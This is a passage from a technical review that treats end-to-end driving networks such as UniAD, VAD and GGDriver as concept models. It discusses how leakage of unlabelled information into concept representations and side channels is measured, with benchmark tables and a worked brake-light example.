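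The heads still matter in training, because learning to produce their outputs improves the features that the planner uses. Weng and colleagues trained versions of this design, each with one task missing. Without the occupancy task, the L2 error rose from 0.57 to 0.82 metres, and the share of plans leaving the road rose from 0.32% to 4.19%. Without the mapping task, the L2 error did not rise, but the share of plans ending up in the wrong lane rose from 1.20% to 3.03%.

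Before settling on this design, Weng and colleagues compared decoded outputs with the queries they were decoded from. They started from a modified UniAD, removed the planner's access to the BEV features, and gave it one other input at a time. Every version also received the route command.

| What the planner received | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Route command only | 4.66 | 5.88% |
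| Decoded boxes | 1.10 | 0.97% |
| Queries from the forecasting stage | 0.54 | 0.14% |
| Decoded map | 1.59 | 1.22% |
| Map queries | 0.58 | 0.20% |
| Decoded occupancy | 3.26 | 1.85% |
| Occupancy queries | 0.78 | 0.38% |
| BEV features and forecasting queries | 0.53 | 0.13% |

In each pair, the queries led to far better plans than the decoded output. A map of lanes and crossings contains no vehicles, yet a planner with only map queries had a collision rate of 0.20%, close to that of the planner with forecasting queries, so the map queries evidently carry more than the map. Much of the extra information may concern the car's own speed, which a planner can infer from BEV features built from successive frames but not from a decoded map. Since these are open-loop tests, knowing the speed alone would sharply cut the L2 error. The gap between queries and decoded output therefore does not show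 how much the queries add about other road users.

### What can change the plan

Guan and colleagues think maps, occupancy and similar representations are useful for planning mainly because they give a network geometry that it can check against other road users, free space and the route. Of these four networks, only UniAD and SparseDrive make such a check on the finished path while driving.

| Network | Inputs to the plan | Decoded outputs that can change it while driving |
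|---|---|---|
| UniAD | The car's own query, informed by object and map queries; BEV features; route command; ego status and earlier frames through the BEV grid; tracked objects' queries from earlier frames | Detection scores, which filter the object queries; predicted positions, which guide attention; occupancy, which moves the waypoints |
| VAD | Object and map queries; route command; ego status and earlier frames through the BEV grid; optionally, ego status given directly | Predicted positions, which guide attention |
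| SparseDrive | Vectors with boxes for objects, and vectors with lines for map elements; front-camera features; predicted own speed; route command; stored vectors from earlier frames | Boxes and map lines, as part of the input; predicted own speed; forecasts, which rule out colliding candidates |
| PARA-Drive | BEV features, including an earlier frame; route command; optionally, ego status and past path | None |

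### Driving networks as concept models

With a side channel ψ(x) and a route command r, the general form for concept models becomes

plan = f(ĉ, ψ(x), r)

Here f is the planner, ĉ stands for the queries, and the detection head is their scoring function. BEV features and ego status belong in ψ(x) when the planner receives them directly. The route command is a separate, human-readable input that describes where the car should go.

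UniAD is a hybrid model with a large side channel, the whole BEV grid. VAD without ego status comes closest to an embedding model, because its planner gets BEV information only through the queries. SparseDrive adds a small side channel from the front camera. PARA-Drive passes no concept vectors to its planner, so it corresponds to the multitask network that Koh and colleagues compared with their bottleneck models.

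The comparison is limited because a bird model has the same 112 concepts for every photograph, while a driving scene can contain any number of objects. Each number in the bird model always refers to the same property, so a person can correct a wing colour by changing a known number. In a driving network, the same query may represent a bus in one scene and nothing in the next. To add a cyclist that the network has missed, a person would first have to choose a query for the cyclist, and in UniAD the filter may already have discarded the best candidate.

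An embedding model can correct a binary concept such as "white wings" by switching between two vectors, but continuous attributes such as "12.4 metres ahead, moving at 6 metres per second" have no such pair. Many vectors would produce the same box, and the planner might respond differently to each.

A dense grid has a label for each cell but no separate vector for each concept. The 256 numbers in one cell of UniAD's grid help produce boxes, lanes and occupancy, and a single car covers many cells. It is easy to change "occupied" to "free" in the display, but removing the car from the BEV features would require consistent changes across all those cells, and there is no rule for making them.

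The scoring function may not use the same vector as the planner. VAD computes each object's box from its query, then updates the query with information from the other queries and the map. The planner receives the updated queries, so the vector for a parked van may also contain information about the pedestrian beside it, which the van's box isn't meant to represent.

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew VAD's flow of information as a causal graph in which the object and map queries share a common cause, the BEV features. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the planner may learn to slow down because of the intersection rather than the braking cars. It may then slow at an empty intersection, or react late to a braking car elsewhere. Tang and colleagues propose changes to VAD that reduce such shortcuts. Their graph also shows why correcting one query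 may not be enough, since another query can carry the same information from the BEV features.

### Ego status as a side channel

Li, Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a side channel can dominate a plan. Their simple network without cameras, which received only ego status and the route command, had an average L2 error of 0.35 metres and a collision rate of 0.37% on nuScenes. VAD with ego status had 0.37 metres and 0.33%, and UniAD with ego status had 0.46 metres and 0.37%. Continuing the current motion works well on nuScenes because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data.

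Omitting ego status from the planner's inputs does not always keep it out of the network. Jiang and colleagues omitted it from VAD's planner in their main results to prevent this shortcut, and reported an error of 0.72 metres. Li, Yu and colleagues found that it was still entering through the BEV grid. When they removed it there too, the error rose to 1.25 metres. UniAD's error was 1.03 metres without ego status, 0.66 metres with it in the BEV grid alone, and 0.46 metres with it in both the grid and the planner.

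They then altered the inputs to the version of VAD whose planner receives ego status, without retraining it. The detection score in the table is the standard nuScenes score, where higher is better.

| Input to VAD | Detection score | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate | Road-boundary crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.5 | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
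| Speed halved | 45.5 | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed increased by half | 45.5 | 3.20 | 3.08% | 7.01% |

When the network was given blank images, it detected nothing, but its planned path moved only slightly further from the human driver's. When it was given a false speed, its detections were as accurate as before, but its path was off by more than three metres on average. A display of the network's detections could therefore mislead a viewer about the quality of its plan.

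The blank images are stronger evidence than the false speeds, because a car moving at half the speed should plan a shorter path. Some of the error in the speed tests is therefore correct behaviour measured against the wrong recording. The cameras still mattered, since collisions and boundary crossings both rose by half or more without them. Li, Yu and colleagues also blanked the images for a VAD whose planner had no ego status, and its plans became much worse. VAD's weak reliance on the cameras therefore came from the added input and the easy test data, not from its design alone.

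This shortcut works less well in later evaluations. On the full nuScenes test set, a planner that knew only the car's own motion had a collision rate of 0.20%, close to the 0.17% for PARA-Drive without ego status. On 686 moments that Weng and colleagues selected from nuScenes, in which the car turns or changes lanes, the rates were 0.94% and 0.14%. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer benchmarks such as NAVSIM and Bench2Drive score how well a plan drives instead of only its distance from a recording. WOD-E2E, a collection of 4,021 segments with unusual situations, compares plans with paths that human raters preferred.

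These benchmarks penalise a planner that ignores the scene, but they do not remove the side channel. GGDriver itself receives speed and acceleration. These inputs are useful because a safe braking distance depends on speed. In PARA-Drive, adding ego status and the past path reduced the collision rate in the 686 difficult moments from 0.14% to 0.05%. A high score on a newer benchmark is evidence that the planner uses the scene, but it does not measure how much any particular path depends on the displayed objects.

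### Planners without perception labels

Some planners now learn without boxes, lanes or occupancy. An early example is a baseline by Li, Yu and colleagues that learned only from recorded paths. It had a lower L2 error than VAD or UniAD when none of them used ego status (0.55 metres, against 1.25 and 1.03), but crossed road boundaries more often than either. Adding map labels to its training reduced the crossings from 4.26% to 2.60% but raised its L2 error to 0.96 metres. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* reported that another planner, trained without hand-drawn 3D labels, had a lower collision rate than UniAD at three seconds (0.43%, against 0.71%).

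By 2026, such planners were competitive on the newer benchmarks. Sun, Li and colleagues describe DrivoR, which condenses each camera image into 16 learned vectors. Its planner and the part that scores candidate paths receive only these vectors from the cameras. On NAVSIM, DrivoR matches or beats planners trained with perception labels.

GGDriver extends this design by processing the part of the scene along each candidate path in more detail. It summarises four camera views in 64 vectors and computes 64 candidate paths from them. For each candidate, it calculates where a three-metre-wide corridor along the path would appear in the images, then attends to the detailed image features there. It uses these features to adjust the path, repeats the process, and then attends to the features along the path again to score it. GGDriver scored 94.2 on NAVSIM and 72.18 on Bench2Drive. The Bench2Drive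 score is well above UniAD's, but below that of Holtz and colleagues, who used a compressed grid and a network trained to detect objects.

This training still uses some labels. On NAVSIM, GGDriver's scorer learns to predict the benchmark's scores for each candidate path, such as whether it causes a collision or stays on the road. To compute those scores, the benchmark's code needs the positions of the road and the other vehicles. The predicted scores are readable and help decide which path the car takes, but they do not identify the vehicle or kerb responsible for a low score.

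GGDriver's interface therefore has no boxes or lanes for a person to compare with the video. The corridor shows exactly which image regions were processed in more detail, on average 8.4 of the 64 blocks that make up the four images. If a pedestrian was inside one of those blocks, the planner had detailed information about that region, but the network may not have recognised a pedestrian. The planner also uses the 64 summary vectors, which cover the whole scene. An engineer could train a probe to draw boxes from these features, but as with PARA-Drive's heads, switching it off would leave the path unchanged.

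## Information leakage and how it is measured

The vectors that a driving planner receives have plenty of room for leakage, which is information beyond a concept's true value. Researchers first found leakage in models that use a single number per concept, which would seem to leave little room for it.

### Concepts that predicted too much

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps to examine Koh and colleagues' bird and X-ray models. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a number inside a network. One of their methods, Integrated Gradients, turns an image of random noise into the real photograph in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. The maps highlighted the entire bird for the concept "wing pattern" and did not highlight the leg for "leg colour".

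These saliency maps are weak evidence of leakage. They looked much the same for independently trained models, whose encoders learn from the concept labels alone. Since all birds of a species share the same labels, an encoder can also infer leg colour from any feature that identifies the species. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to this task.

In their other, more direct experiment, they trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error in arthritis grades.

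| What the predictor receives | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Predictions from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predictions from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten did. The concept's true value could not predict the grade that well, so training must have put other information about the grade into the number representing the concept. This was possible because an X-ray concept has only a few possible values, while the number can vary continuously.

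Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential models perform about as well as the true values allow, since training does not reward their encoders for learning about the grade. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because the sequential model's error was lower than that of the true value for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and equal for the tenth.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that sequential models do leak, using images of handwritten digits. As Lockhart and colleagues describe the experiment, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones using just two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues then removed every 3 and 4 from the data. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values carried no information about parity. Four of the eight remaining digits are odd, so guessing would be right about half the time, but the model was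 right about 69% of the time.

The encoder in this experiment was never trained on parity, but its score for "is a 3" still varied with the shape of the digit, and the predictor could learn which scores tended to go with odd digits. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test and got 67.3% accuracy with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones. When they kept the 3s and 4s, soft concepts gave 64.2% and hard concepts gave 59.6%. The hard-concept result is almost exactly the 60% that the two concepts allow, since they determine parity for a fifth of the images and the predictor has to guess on the rest.

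A simpler dataset from Lockhart and colleagues shows how leakage works. It has four clusters of points at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The correct answers for the clusters, from bottom to top, are no, yes, no, yes. Knowing the concept doesn't help predict the answer, because each half contains one yes cluster and one no cluster. But a classifier that learns the concept gives more extreme scores to points farther from the dividing line, so its score separates all four clusters. A predictor that used this score was right 85.6% of the time. With hard concepts, which are only yes or no, accuracy fell to 49.5%.

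Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage entirely to soft scores. But in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) cite a finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that hard concepts also leak, though less. This can happen whenever a detector's mistakes follow a pattern. If a detector misses vehicles mainly when their brake lights are off, even a "vehicle" or "no vehicle" output carries some information about brake lights.

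### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ its representation in the model, and Y the correct final answer. Task leakage is the extra information that the representation carries about the answer:

task leakage = I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)

People choose concepts that help with the task, so a concept can legitimately carry some information about the answer. The formula therefore subtracts the information that the concept's true value would provide. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) divides the difference by H(Y), the total uncertainty about the answer, and counts negative results as zero.

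Inter-concept leakage concerns pairs of concepts. In the form that Parisini and colleagues use, before any scaling, it is

inter-concept leakage = I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

The second term again removes the legitimate information. Birds with black wings often have dark bodies, so accurate representations of these two concepts should carry some information about each other.

Espinosa Zarlenga defines inter-concept leakage by how much one concept's representation reveals about another concept's true value. This definition and the pairwise formula can give different results. For example, if two concept scores both rise in bright light, they carry extra information about each other, which the pairwise formula counts, but neither score necessarily reveals anything more about the other concept's true value.

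### The brake-light example

A driving example shows how a concept can be perfectly accurate and still leak. Suppose there is a vehicle ahead half the time, and its brake lights are on in half of those cases. The car must brake only for a vehicle with its brake lights on. The model has one concept, "vehicle ahead", and its predictor brakes when the concept's score is above 0.8.

| Situation | Probability | Score | Correct action | Action if the true label replaces the score |
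|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle | 1/2 | 0 | Continue | Continue |
| Vehicle, brake lights off | 1/4 | 0.7 | Continue | Brake |
| Vehicle, brake lights on | 1/4 | 0.95 | Brake | Brake |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score identifies every vehicle correctly. A display based on it would show a vehicle exactly when there is one, and the car would always take the correct action.

The car must brake a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the correct action is

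H(Y) = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.81 bits

Knowing only whether there is a vehicle leaves no uncertainty about the correct action in half the cases and one bit in the other half, or 0.5 bits on average. The true concept therefore carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about the action. The score determines the action completely, so it carries all 0.81 bits. Task leakage is the difference, 0.5 bits.

Now suppose someone overwrites the score with the true label, 1 for a vehicle and 0 for none. Because 1 is above the braking threshold, the car now brakes for every vehicle. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, entirely because of unnecessary stops. The overwrite should have changed nothing, since no concept was wrong.

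No predictor could do better than 75% from the true concept alone, because a vehicle's brake lights are as likely to be on as off. Overwriting the score removed the information about the brake lights, and the model lost its extra accuracy. A person who saw only "vehicle ahead: yes" on the display could not have known that the score carried this information.

### Leakage that a difference can hide

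Subtracting one quantity of information from another can conceal leakage when the concept predictions are inaccurate. The representation and the true value together carry a certain amount of information about the answer, and splitting that total in two ways gives

I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) − I(Y;C|Ĉ)

The first term on the right is the information that the representation adds once the true value is known. The second is the information that the model has lost, which the true value would still add once the representation is known. In the brake-light example the second term is zero, because the score is enough to tell exactly whether there is a vehicle. A poorer detector might lose 0.2 bits by missing vehicles and gain 0.2 bits from brake lights. Its task leakage would then be zero even though its score carried unlabelled information about braking.

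Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the first term directly:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

This version also connects leakage to completeness. A model computes its representations from the input, so they cannot add more information about Y to the true concepts than the input could. The leakage is therefore at most I(Y;X|C), which measures how incomplete a concept set is. In the brake-light example both are 0.5 bits, so the score supplies all the information about Y that the single concept leaves out.

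If a set of concepts is complete, their representations taken together cannot leak in this sense. A single representation can still leak relative to its own label alone. For example, the score for bone spurs might also contain information about a narrowed joint space, which matters to anyone interpreting that score.

### Predicting a concept does not confine a vector to it

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept training does not penalize extra information. In their terms, training makes a representation Z "sufficient" for C, meaning that Z contains everything needed to predict C, but does not make it "minimal", which would require Z to contain nothing else. If a representation has 256 numbers and the concept head uses only the first, the other 255 can take any values without affecting the concept loss.

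The concept loss only loosely constrains even a single number. When a vehicle is present, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability that it is there. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 give losses that differ by only 0.0009, but their logits are 6.9 and 9.2. A predictor that receives logits could use that gap to tell braking vehicles from others, while the gap would barely change the concept loss.

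As their measure of the excess, Almudévar and colleagues use

I(Z;X|C)

which is the information that Z holds about the input X once the concept's true value is known. It is zero only if the true value accounts for everything about Z except random noise.

I(Z;X|C) is broader than task leakage because it includes details that are useless for the answer. In the brake-light example, suppose that half the vehicles are dark and half are light, independently of their brake lights, and that the score also varies slightly with colour. I(Z;X|C) would then rise from 0.5 to 1 bit, but task leakage would stay at 0.5 bits because a vehicle's colour has no bearing on whether the car must brake.

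They call their alternative, which trains each representation to be predictable from the concept's true value, the minimal concept bottleneck model. A second small network makes the prediction, and training penalises the encoder for straying from it. For a yes-or-no concept, the predicted value is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each representation. Under these settings the penalty for one concept is

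½ (z̄(x) − 3)² when the concept is true

where z̄(x) is the encoder's output before the noise. If the encoder gave 2 for vehicles with their brake lights off and 4 for those with them on, it would pay a penalty of ½ in both cases. It could avoid the penalty only by giving 3 for both, and the brake-light information would then be gone. A correction is also well defined in such a model, because the user sets the representation to 3 or −3, the values around which training has gathered it.

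The penalty's weight determines how strictly the model enforces this. With one concept and a strict penalty, the braking model could not exceed 75% accuracy. To recover the rest, someone would have to label the brake lights and add them as a second concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign because the labels needed to replace it are often missing.

According to Moreau and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including incomplete concepts, too little weight on the concept labels in training, and a predictor of the wrong form. For example, if a linear predictor cannot compute the answer from the concepts, joint training can lead the encoder to compute the answer itself and include it in one of the concept scores.

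### Estimating leakage from data

All the probabilities are known in the brake-light example, but with a real network, researchers have to estimate the information from a finite set of examples.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage with two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and their representations together. They estimate the uncertainty that remains in each case by averaging −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer. If the second classifier has less uncertainty, the difference is the estimated leakage.

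The classifiers' probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Makonnen and colleagues calibrate them with a single scaling factor. The estimate will be too low if the classifier with access to the representations is too weak to use them, and too high if the classifier for the true concepts is weak.

They tested the method on artificial data with controlled leakage. They built the "predicted" concepts by formula, without training a network, and added extra information at 30 different levels. The datasets had 500 to 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 input features, and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, though more steadily with some classifiers than others. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which indicates estimation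 error because true leakage cannot be negative. The method is therefore better at tracking large changes in leakage than at showing that a model has none.

Moreau and colleagues needed an estimate that they could reduce during training. Sorting the scores into bins and counting them would not work, because a small change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin and so gives no gradient. They instead place a small bell curve on each observed score and add the curves to get a smooth distribution. The estimated information is

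Î(Ĉ;Y) = (1/N) Σ log [ p̂(ĉᵢ | yᵢ) / p̂(ĉᵢ) ]

where the top of the fraction uses only examples with the same answer as example i, and the bottom uses all examples. If scores are distributed in the same way for every answer, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. Training adds a penalty for the squared difference between this estimate and the same estimate for the true concept. The penalty applies in both directions, so a representation that carries less information than its concept also counts as an error.

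Before adding this penalty, Moreau and colleagues measured leakage in a jointly trained model that sorts news articles with photographs into categories. The model was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for a similar network with no concepts. The concepts it predicted least accurately had the most task leakage, and task leakage tended to occur with inter-concept leakage.

These measurements depend on the labels as well as the model, because they compare the representation with recorded labels that may differ from the true values. Moreau and colleagues had a language model propose the concepts, then used other networks to score how well each concept matched the article and photograph. If a score describes the photograph poorly, a representation that describes the photograph better will appear to leak.

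### A model that scores almost zero

A low leakage score does not show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* demonstrates this with models that sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, using body parts as concepts. One of these models, an energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM), predicts the robot's type directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, and then predicts it from the concepts.

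The benchmark's developers calculated task leakage and inter-concept leakage for four designs. In another test, they replaced a model's concept representations with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This doesn't change the model's answer for any concept, so a change in accuracy shows that the model had been using something other than those answers.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy change with its own rounded answers |
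|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions over vectors | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The ECBM had almost no leakage by either measure, but its concepts had no influence on its uncorrected answers. It gets the information for those answers from the image, so it doesn't need to encode extra information in its concept scores. PARA-Drive's planner likewise doesn't use the decoded boxes, so a test could find very little leakage in them without showing anything about how the car plans.

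The standard model shows the opposite mismatch. Its task leakage was about 30 times the ECBM's, but rounding its answers did not change its accuracy, so the extra information in its scores evidently did not affect its decisions. The leakage figures come from a single training run of each model, while the accuracy changes are averages over ten runs and cover only the robots whose concepts the developers replaced.

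Leaked information can also be present in a form the predictor cannot use. In this benchmark, some test robots had types of feet that were absent from training, so all six foot concepts were false for them. A probe trained on the concept embedding model's vectors for these robots could still tell pointed feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy in each of four runs. A probe trained on robots with the foot types seen in training was only 30% to 90% accurate on the robots with unseen types. The model's own predictor was also trained on the seen types, and it made little use of the information.

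When a network had labelled the concepts automatically, the standard design depended on leakage. Rounding the design's concept scores reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, and replacing them with the true labels reduced it by 14.7 points. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing the original scores rather than from the values that replaced them.

### What measuring driving queries would require

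To apply these methods to a driving network, a researcher must first choose what to predict. A path of six waypoints has too many possible values for a simple classifier, so the researcher might start with a narrower question, such as whether the human driver brakes within the next two seconds.

The car's own speed and route also help to predict braking, and a query may contain traces of both because the network computes it from BEV features. To avoid counting these as hidden information about other vehicles, the estimate would have to take them as given:

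I(Y;Q|C,S,R)

Here Y is whether the driver brakes, Q is the query, C is the object's true label, S is the ego status and R is the route command. As in Makonnen and colleagues' method, one classifier would predict Y from C, S and R, and the other would also receive Q.

What counts as leakage depends on the choice of C. If C is only the box of a parked van, information about a nearby pedestrian in the van's query counts as leakage. If C includes the true boxes and lanes for the whole scene, the pedestrian's position no longer counts, and leakage is limited to information that boxes and lanes don't capture, such as brake lights or a turned head.

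The researcher also has to match each query to an object in every scene. In VAD, the researcher would have to use the updated query that the planner receives, not the earlier one from which the network computes the box. Many of VAD's queries have no box. The researcher could label these "no object", and anything useful they contain would then be leakage.

A classifier could easily memorise particular streets, because each query has 256 numbers and nuScenes has only about 1,000 drives, whose consecutive frames are nearly identical. Testing it on separate drives would guard against this. The researcher could also shuffle the queries among objects with similar labels, speeds and routes. This breaks any link between a query's extra contents and the driver's action, so a sound estimator should give a value close to zero.

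Weng and colleagues found that planners did much better with queries than with decoded boxes, but their experiment cannot replace such a measurement. The boxes were predictions and contained mistakes, so some of the difference may reflect errors in decoding.

### Side channels, causal confusion and uncertainty

Leaked information reaches the predictor through the concept's own representation, while a side channel bypasses that representation. Espinosa Zarlenga treats side channels as one source of leakage, since both give the predictor unlabelled information. But they behave differently when someone corrects a concept. In the brake-light example, overwriting the score destroyed the information about brake lights. That information would have survived if it had arrived through a side channel such as UniAD's BEV grid.

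Causal confusion occurs when a planner relies on something that accompanied the right action in training but was not the reason for it. Makonnen and colleagues class leakage as a form of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on convenient correlations. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that such shortcuts are a general weakness of neural networks and that treating them as leakage obscures where they come from. The brake-light example supports separating leakage from causal confusion, because the score leaks but brake lights are a good reason to brake. A planner could also be causally confused without leakage if it received only true boxes and lanes and learned to slow down at every junction. CausalVAD, Tang and colleagues' modified version of VAD, is designed to remove misleading correlations from the queries, which is different from limiting each query to the contents of its box.

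Uncertainty is harder to separate from leakage. If a hedge half hides a cyclist, a score of 0.6 reasonably reflects what the cameras show, and a careful planner should use it. But even once the true label is known, the score carries information about how visible the cyclist was. If visibility also affects how the driver behaves, that information is leakage under the formulas.

Calibration helps distinguish leakage from uncertainty in simple cases. In the brake-light example, every object scored 0.7 is a vehicle, so a calibrated score would be 1, and the gap between 0.7 and 0.95 cannot reflect uncertainty about whether a vehicle is there. Real cases may involve both. Lit brake lights make a vehicle easier to detect at night, so a well-calibrated detector could give braking vehicles higher scores.

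Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty about a concept and discard other information by averaging many hard (rounded) predictions. This had worked well where the uncertainty was informative. On the four-cluster data, it cut accuracy from 85.6% to 49.7%, as expected for a useless concept. Averaging the predictions without rounding them first left accuracy at 83.7%, so information was still leaking.

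The method worked less well on a third dataset, where the concept was only slightly ambiguous for one of the two classes. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary soft scores. Some of that difference must be leakage and some may be useful uncertainty that rounding discarded, but the two accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine how much is due to each.

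## Whether unlabelled information should reach the planner

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models built on human-labelled concepts often need some leakage to be useful. The argument also applies to driving, because labels omit things that affect how a car should drive, and a planner that receives only labelled properties cannot respond to those things. People are unlikely to accept a much worse driver in return for a readable interface, so the planner needs a second source of information, such as the unlabelled part of a query or the BEV features. An opponent can reply that engineers could label the missing things instead, or that planners lose little without them. The second source may also make the network harder to correct.

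### What driving labels leave out

Modular systems usually pass on only a few measurements of each road user, as *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes. Engineers also have to choose the classes of object. A ball rolling into the road may mean that a child is about to follow, but *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that perception engineers must first decide to make "ball" a detectable class. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) objects to modular designs because they assume that people can list every relevant feature and driving situation in advance. Unusual behaviour is particularly difficult to handle, and according to *Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024), camera images reveal it better than bounding boxes alone.

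Some of the missing information would be easy to label. An annotator can mark whether a vehicle's indicator is on, and the network can then predict this as one more number per vehicle. Labels that record which patches of ground are occupied can cover debris that fits no known class. UniAD could still miss such debris, because its occupancy grid depends on the objects it tracks. A pedestrian's gaze is harder to label, because annotators often cannot see it in the recording and a yes-or-no label would not distinguish a glance from a long look.

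An unlabelled detail matters only while it can't be inferred from the labels. Before a parked car pulls out, its indicator may be the only sign that it will move. A second later, its heading and speed show that it is pulling out, and the indicator adds almost nothing. The incompleteness of a set of driving labels, I(Y;X|C), may therefore be close to zero on average over a dataset but large in the few moments that lead to a collision.

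### The measured cost of decoded interfaces

Weng and colleagues' planners did far better with queries than with decoded outputs, but the car's own speed may explain much of that difference. Experiments on forecasting other vehicles' movements give another estimate of what decoding loses.

In *Accelerating Online Mapping and Behavior Prediction via Direct BEV Feature Attention*, Gu, Song and colleagues (2024) took four networks that draw a map from camera images and connected each to two forecasting networks, HiVT and DenseTNT. In the baseline, the forecaster received the decoded map as lines and shapes, along with the vehicles' recorded tracks. In the alternative, BEV features from inside the map network replaced or supplemented part of that input. Each forecaster predicted six possible paths per vehicle, and the table shows how far the end of the best one was from the vehicle's true position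 after three seconds.

| Map network | HiVT, decoded map | HiVT, BEV features | DenseTNT, decoded map | DenseTNT, BEV features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 0.89 m | 0.74 m | 2.07 m | 1.47 m |
| StreamMapNet | 0.86 m | 0.77 m | 1.71 m | 1.37 m |
| MapTRv2 | 0.83 m | 0.78 m | 2.35 m | 2.30 m |
| MapTRv2 with lane centrelines | 0.75 m | 0.73 m | 1.32 m | 1.36 m |

The BEV features reduced the error by up to 29%, but the benefit almost vanished when the decoded map included lane centrelines. Adding centrelines cut DenseTNT's error with MapTRv2 from 2.35 to 1.32 metres, lower than any version with BEV features and no centrelines. Much of the error that decoding seemed to add for this forecaster came from the missing centreline labels.

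The features came from networks trained to draw maps, but they evidently also carried information about how vehicles were moving, which no map label would supply. MapTR and StreamMapNet combine the current frame with earlier ones, and their features reduced the final error by about 19% on average. Features from the two versions of MapTRv2, which use only the current frame, reduced it by about 2%. When Gu and colleagues replaced the vehicles' recorded tracks with BEV features, using StreamMapNet and DenseTNT, the error still fell by 20%.

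An interface can also carry more information and remain readable. Gu and colleagues tested an earlier method that passes on the decoded map together with the uncertainty in each point's position. The method lowered HiVT's error with all four maps but raised DenseTNT's with three of them, so extra readable information does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate.

A modular forecaster has also beaten end-to-end networks. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) gave LaPred, a conventional forecaster, the decoded detections and tracks of two end-to-end networks, ViP3D and UniAD, and compared its forecasts with the networks' own. Their main score counts a forecast as correct only if the detected vehicle is within two metres of a real one and the forecast ends within four metres of the real vehicle's final position. It also penalises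 missed vehicles and false detections. LaPred scored 0.113 with ViP3D's outputs, against ViP3D's 0.034, and 0.143 with UniAD's outputs, against UniAD's 0.117. However, for correctly detected vehicles, UniAD's forecasts ended closer to the true position than LaPred's (3.26 metres away, against 4.21).

The comparison with UniAD favours LaPred because LaPred had a hand-made map, while UniAD generated its own. In a separate test with true tracks, replacing LaPred's hand-made map with one generated by a network reduced its score from 0.760 to 0.499, even after retraining. ViP3D also had a hand-made map, but emptying it barely changed ViP3D's forecasts. LaPred may therefore have won because it was a better forecaster, despite receiving less information about each vehicle.

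Errors in the decoded outputs were a larger problem than anything the boxes left out. LaPred scored 0.588 with true detections and tracks, but 0.123 with UniAD's and the same number of forecasts per vehicle. Even the true tracks contained only positions over time, with no indicators or gaze.

An earlier result supports forecasting directly from sensor data. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect where objects would be in the future and then trace each one back to its present position. The network was more accurate than modular alternatives, but it was also more accurate than other end-to-end networks, so the interface between modules cannot fully explain the improvement.

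These studies measured forecasts of other vehicles, not the car's own plan. They support giving a planner more than today's decoded outputs, but also show that better labels and more accurate perception can recover much of the loss from using those outputs alone.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga defends only leakage that is benign, meaning that it meets two conditions. The conditions assume that each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into C̄ᵢ, the part a person changes when correcting the concept, and a residual Rᵢ, which holds everything else.

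Sufficiency means that the residuals supply all the useful information missing from the labels:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

R stands for all the residuals together. The right-hand side is how incomplete the concept set is, and the left-hand side is how much of that gap the residuals fill.

Localisation means that information about a concept stays in the part that a person would correct:

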